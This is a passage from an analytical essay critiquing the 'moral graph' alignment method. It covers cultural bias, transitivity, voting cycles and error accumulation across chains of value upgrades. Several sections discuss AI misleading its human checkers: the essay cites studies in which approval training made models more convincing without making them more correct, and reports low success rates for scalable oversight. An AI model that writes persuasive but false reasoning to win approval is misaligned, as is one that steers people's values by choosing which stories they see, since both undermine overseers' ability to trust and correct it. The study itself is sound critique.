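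Other work has found a similar pattern. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched American cultural norms closely and adapted less well to others. These results come from models of the period when GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they are relevant to the 2023 trial, but newer models may behave differently.

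The usual measurements are crude because they hide disagreement within countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses answers from 55 countries on 19 issues, such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. It gives each country one average score per issue, from −1 for "never justifiable" to 1 for "always justifiable". A country split evenly between "never" and "always" would score 0, as would a country where everyone's view is in the middle. A model could match the average in both countries, yet its answer would reflect almost nobody's view in the divided one.

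*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), a critique of such tests, objects that ratings strip moral judgments of their context and recommends also asking people for narrative explanations. This supports the institute's decision to use stories and interviews instead of a scale from one to ten. But the critique adds that tests built on scenarios often reflect Western ideas of autonomy, as the astronomy story does. Nobody in that story depends on the narrator, who is worn out by her routine, notices while talking with a friend how much their shared interest excites her, and grows by following that interest.

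A skew in GPT-4's survey answers doesn't prove that its stories are skewed, since it wrote about whichever pair of values it received. The skew would more likely show in the pairs it proposed and in the good it named as common to both values. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts on the same cards, adding an instruction to answer as a parent in Lagos or Shanghai would, and counting how often GPT-4 proposed the opposite direction.

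### The same pairs in several countries

Kohlberg's colleagues tried to answer the charge of cultural bias by collecting the same judgments in other countries, and a similar test is needed here. The organisers could have writers in each country produce a story for both directions of each of the 100 existing edges, then ask people there whether the narrators became wiser. They would report the share of edges that reverse between countries. An edge reverses if, for example, readers in one country approve more of the move from discipline to curiosity and readers in another approve more of the move back.

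Some edges will seem to reverse between countries by chance. Suppose readers in both countries truly favour one direction by ten percentage points, with about 60% approval overall. If 100 people in each country read each story, the two countries will appear to disagree on about 14% of such edges. So the organisers should also compare two separate groups of Americans. If 15% of edges reverse between the American groups and 18% between Americans and Nigerians, culture makes little difference to the edges. If the second figure is 40%, the graph largely reflects American judgments. A sample of 2,000 people per country would be enough if each person read ten stories.

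Local writers matter as much as local readers. Here is an invented result for discipline and curiosity, showing by how many points approval of the move to curiosity exceeds approval of the move back:

| Readers | Stories by GPT-4 | Stories by Nigerian writers |
|---|---|---|
| American | +18 | +6 |
| Nigerian | +15 | −9 |

When people who know their lives tell both stories, Nigerian readers think the move back to discipline is the wiser one. If the organisers had used only GPT-4's stories, they would have reported that Americans and Nigerians agree, because GPT-4 made the case for curiosity well in both countries and the case for discipline badly.

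The word "wiser" needs checking too. Readers in twelve countries largely agreed about which kinds of people seem reflective, and they linked reflection with wisdom, so the word probably translates fairly well. But they were rating people rather than values. Two translators may also choose words that differ in how much they suggest age, learning or obedience to tradition. Having a second translator translate the question back into English would catch the worst cases.

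A reversal between two cultures might reflect different circumstances rather than different values. In a country where a single examination decides who goes to university, a boy who follows his interests for a year may lose his chance of a place, and American readers might favour discipline there too. The organisers could test this by adding the examination to the story they show Americans. If the Americans changed their answers, the two groups had been judging different situations, and the graph would only need a narrower context, such as "when motivation is an issue and one examination decides a child's future". Klingefjord and colleagues expect some disagreements to be resolved in this way.

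If the Americans still called the move to curiosity wiser, knowing what the boy would lose by it, the two countries would disagree about how to live. An arrow in either direction would then reflect the view of whichever side had more voters, and pooling the countries into one sample would hide this. India and China together have more than eight times as many people as the United States, so a representative world sample could reverse the American arrow without anyone having learned anything. Where readers disagree in this way, it seems better to leave the pair without an arrow and let the model tell the father that thoughtful people in different places have answered his question differently.

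## Long chains of upgrades and AI wiser than its judges

If thoughtful people in Ohio and Jakarta disagree about which of two values is wiser, there may be a still wiser value that would satisfy both but that nobody has thought of. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could find such values. It would add them to the moral graph with reasons for each upgrade, and people would check the upgrades one at a time. They admit that without such help, the graph can only be as wise as people already are and may do poorly in situations that nobody has faced.

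The institute set three conditions for this plan in *OpenAI x DFT*. The AI must not be able to write plausible-sounding reasoning for just any move, people must still be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues think the 2023 trial gives some hope, because in their view participants came to endorse values that others had judged wiser than their own. But those values came from other Americans, and nobody in the trial had to judge a value that ordinary people couldn't have thought of.

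### Reasoning that is hard to fake

A checker who rejects 95% of bad moves can still be unreliable, because an AI can write many stories for the same bad move. If each story has an independent 5% chance of getting past her, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with twenty stories and 99% with a hundred. A capable AI could test its drafts on a simulated reader first, so she might never see the failures. The AI need not intend to deceive her. If its training rewards it whenever people accept an arrow, the training will favour whatever stories people accept.

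Something like this has already happened with questions that have known answers. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

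The organisers could make faking harder by having a second AI attack each proposed move or write the best story for the reverse move. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately, by up to about ten percentage points, after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate probably helps less with values, because an opponent can't cite a clinical trial, but it would at least give readers the pianist's story as well as the astronomer's.

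### Reasoning that people can still check

Some sceptics think people could not check a superintelligence at all. They compare us to chimpanzees planning how to manage humans for the chimpanzees' benefit. However careful the plan, it would fail, because chimpanzees understand almost nothing of what people do.

The comparison is too pessimistic about some kinds of checking. A student can check a proof she could never have found, because each line follows from earlier ones by rules she knows. But a moral argument has no such rules, so a reader checks it mostly against her own experience, and the values a superintelligence might add are the ones she has the least experience with.

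Klingefjord and colleagues mention talking with hundreds of millions of people at once, a situation no human has been in. Suppose an AI proposed that a chatbot in this situation should sometimes vary its advice, so that a mistake doesn't reach everybody. A participant might find this sensible, or think it unfair to the people who get the worse advice. She has never advised a million people, so she has no memory to help her decide.

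The plan also lets weaker AI systems do some of the checking, with people checking those systems. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its teacher, so a strong model can learn something useful from flawed supervision. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, simple training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the two models. Of the experiment's three kinds of task, this is the closest to judging values. The experiment also didn't test a strong model that wanted to mislead its teacher, which would be a different problem.

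In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested weaker language models overseeing stronger ones in four games. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if it passed up through systems of intermediate strength, as the moral graph plan suggests. For a gap at which the stronger player would win about ten contests in eleven, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Using more weak checkers may not help much either, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

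These results are discouraging for a plan that relies on people to recognise a false gain in wisdom. The games had winners, so the researchers could count the failures. If people accepted a false gain from a superintelligence, nobody would have a correct answer to check it against.

### Does "wiser" carry over?

Even if people could check every step in a chain of upgrades, the last value might not be wiser than the first. Suppose participants agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and that helping a child find his own reasons to work is wiser than curiosity. PageRank then counts support for curiosity towards helping the child find his own reasons, which makes sense only if that is also wiser than discipline. A relation is *transitive* if it always carries over in this way. "Taller than" is transitive, but "beat at tennis" is not, because Ann can beat Ben and Ben can beat Cara while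 Cara beats Ann.

Klingefjord and colleagues say that transitivity seems to hold for at least one "step", and that it needs more research. Their evidence is that 89% of participants said their value's position between its two neighbours was fair. These participants accepted an arrow into their value and an arrow out of it, but nobody asked them to compare the two neighbours with each other, which would test transitivity.

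The philosopher Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, argues that even "better than" may not be transitive. He asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. He then describes two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the extra bite, however long the lives are. He estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked agree on each answer.

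The two answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. Suppose we start with the life that includes torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and much longer. According to the audience's answer about pain, each life is worse than the one before. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. That life should then be far worse than the life with torture, but almost nobody believes this. Stuart Rachels devised the original argument of this kind. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) discusses a version in which the pain starts at one year and doubles in length 25 times, so the mild pain at the end lasts more than 33 million years.

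Values can form a chain like this too. The frank man tells his friend plainly that her novel isn't ready. Then he learns to say it slightly more gently, which spares her a lot of hurt and makes her only a little less likely to understand him. He keeps making changes like this. If the chance that she understands him starts at 95% and falls by eight percentage points with each of ten changes, it ends at 15%. Readers might call him wiser at every step, but they would be appalled by the last step compared with the first, because he now lets her give up her job for a book he thinks is poor.

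Rachels (1998) credits Temkin with the explanation that this can happen because different factors may matter in different comparisons. When the man changes his wording slightly, her feelings stand out because so little clarity is lost. But when we compare his first approach with his last, we notice most whether she knows the truth.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that ever smaller reductions in pain might never add up to a large one, much as Achilles never seems to catch the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Carlson answers in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the problem disappears if all the reductions are the same size, as the eight-point losses are here.

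### What philosophers say in defence of transitivity

Many philosophers would rather give up one of the judgments about pain than transitivity. Nebel's argument starts with a life that contains a year of agony and just enough ecstasy to make it neutral overall. If we make the agony milder and longer step by step, each life seems worse than the last, and after a few steps the life is clearly bad. Anything worse than a bad life must be bad, so the final life, with its mild pain and the same ecstasy, is bad. Yet it seems better than the first life, which was not bad. Nebel thinks that nothing bad can be better than something that isn't bad, so at least one of these judgments must be wrong.

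He tentatively compares the mistake to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* offers a psychological explanation, that people simplify choices between similar options in a way that can make their preferences circular. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that the beliefs Temkin describes are incompatible but mostly keeps transitivity, though with some unease about one example involving infinity. Temkin used to claim that transitivity fails. He now says only that we can't keep transitivity and both judgments about pain, and compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several balls but can't bear to lose any.

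The moral graph has a problem whether or not "wiser than" is transitive. If it isn't, the value at the end of a chain may not be wiser than the value at the start, even if people judged every step correctly. If it is, at least one step in the frank man's story was a mistake, though each looked fine on its own.

The remedy is again to compare the ends of the chain directly. Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012) concludes from Temkin's book that people who believe in transitivity can expect many piecemeal improvements to add up, while people who doubt it have to make much more global comparisons. For the moral graph, this would mean writing one more story for each chain, about someone who moves straight from the lowest value to the highest, and asking new readers whether that person became wiser.

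### The order of the steps

A group's majority judgments can form a cycle even if each member's judgments are consistent, as Condorcet also discovered. Suppose fifteen parents rank discipline, curiosity and the child's own reasons from most to least wise. Five rank curiosity first, then discipline, then the child's own reasons. Another five rank the child's own reasons first, then curiosity, then discipline. The other five rank discipline first, then the child's own reasons, then curiosity.

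Ten of the fifteen will then approve a move from discipline to curiosity, ten from curiosity to the child's own reasons, and ten from the child's own reasons back to discipline. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute does not create an edge where there would be a loop. If the organisers apply this rule by refusing whichever edge would close the loop, the result depends on the order in which people judge the pairs.

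| Moves judged before the loop closes | Value at the top |
|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity, curiosity to own reasons | Own reasons |
| Curiosity to own reasons, own reasons to discipline | Discipline |
| Own reasons to discipline, discipline to curiosity | Curiosity |

Ignoring every edge in the loop, as the institute did in the trial, is fairer, but it gets harder as the graph grows. If an AI has built forty more values on curiosity before anyone notices the loop, ignoring the edges will leave those forty values without support.

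Order can matter for one person as well. A woman who cares about loyalty reads two stories. In one, the narrator learns never to repeat what a friend tells her in confidence. In the other, the narrator learns that loyalty to a friend doesn't excuse letting strangers come to harm. Later a builder friend tells the woman he has been hiding unsafe wiring in people's houses.

If she read the story about strangers before the one about confidences, she probably thinks a promise of secrecy has obvious exceptions, and she reports him. If keeping confidences had become part of who she is before she read about the strangers, she may see that story as one about betrayal and reject it. She endorsed every step she took in both cases, but she warns the families only in the first.

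### Ten steps, each 95% reliable

Suppose that "wiser" does carry over and that order makes no difference. If people judge each step correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, their chance of judging all ten steps correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Chance of judging each step correctly | No error in 10 steps | No error in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
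| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The 80% row is the limit for a very large crowd in the earlier example where everyone reads the same story and one story in five is misleading.

One mistake doesn't have to spoil the chain if later judgments can undo it. If every later step had a 50% chance of correcting an error, the chain would be on the right track about 91% of the time after ten steps. But the method gives readers little chance to correct mistakes, because each story only has them judge whether a new value improves on the one just before it. If the frank man has already gone too far towards flattery, a slightly more truthful kind of flattery will look like progress. To repair the mistake, readers would need to see his original frankness again.

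Errors do the most damage when they all lean in one direction. Suppose each of 100 steps is off by one unit on a scale from family duty to personal choice. If the errors are equally likely to go either way, the chain will typically end about ten units from where it should be. If the readers and the AI both lean slightly towards personal choice, and every error goes that way, it will end 100 units away, though no single step will have looked biased.

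*Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, an essay draft posted as a forum comment, gives a historical example of such a chain. Filial piety in China became more and more extreme, until people admired someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for an ailing parent. The essay attributes these changes to competition for status and suggests that they feel like moral progress to the people involved. A son in any generation could have told a sincere transition story about how he used to think bringing medicine was enough.

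In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a set of tests for studying how AI could keep up with long-term moral change. It uses nine centuries of historical texts and language models trained on them. The tests measure whether a training method can follow changing values, predict the next change, and cope with people and AI influencing each other. But a method that predicted every change would predict the bad ones too, so predicting history well doesn't show that an AI can tell progress from drift.

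### An endpoint that the starting person rejects

Suppose someone sees the value at the top of a long chain before taking any of the steps, and she finds it monstrous. She doesn't seem bound to accept it just because she would endorse each step, but her refusal doesn't prove that the chain went wrong. Most of the crowd at the public torture in Paris in 1757 would probably have rejected our view of punishment, and we think they would have been mistaken. But a son at the start of the chain that led to the broth would have been right to refuse.

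In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. He calls the gap between a person's present and improved wishes "distance". At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would find the improved wish incomprehensible.

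Yudkowsky thinks an AI should pay more attention to warnings from our distant selves than to their instructions. If our far wiser selves would probably greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, an AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

A model with a moral graph could follow a similar rule. When a father asks for advice, it could use values high in the graph to avoid harming him, but recommend only the value one step above his own. He could try that value and then decide whether to go further. Edelman and Klingefjord's proposed setting for how far to follow a chain would allow this, but a model that always uses the top-ranked value would not work this way.

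Klingefjord and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky's proposal because it treats people as black boxes. An AI would predict what they would want, and nobody could inspect the prediction. In a moral graph, real people approve every arrow, and anyone can trace a piece of advice back to the people who supported it, which is a genuine advantage. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky himself recommends his proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals. But his proposal is based on what people would think if they knew much more, whereas the moral graph is based on what they think after reading a short story.

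In *CEV*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, a commenter suggests working out what humanity coherently wants before extrapolating it, because agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate. The moral graph method checks for agreement at every step, which should help keep people's views from diverging, though a series of steps they agree on might still lead to a bad endpoint.

Philosophers raised related problems about *ideal advisers* in the 1990s. Peter Railton had proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. David Sobel objected that no single person could have all the information, because a person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and living one kind of life can spoil her ability to appreciate another. Someone who has spent years as a celebrity may no longer be able to tell what a quiet life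 is like for someone who has known nothing else. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved self might see her ordinary self's life as many of us see life after severe brain damage, and think it not worth living.

Connie Rosati added that the changes needed to understand every possible life might turn the adviser into someone quite different, whose advice would have no special authority over the person she used to be. A chain of small steps partly answers Rosati, because the starting person can take each step herself and stop whenever she likes, rather than obey a stranger. It doesn't answer Sobel, because the person who completes the chain may have lost the ability to appreciate where she began.

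In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and must create themselves, often in the here and now. This applies to the woman whose friend hid the unsafe wiring. Depending on the order of the stories, she could become someone who reports him or someone who keeps his secret, and either self would approve of how she got there. She can't settle the matter by asking what her wiser self would do, because she has two possible wiser selves, and they disagree. She has to decide what kind of friend to be, and an AI that chose which story to show her first might make that decision for her.
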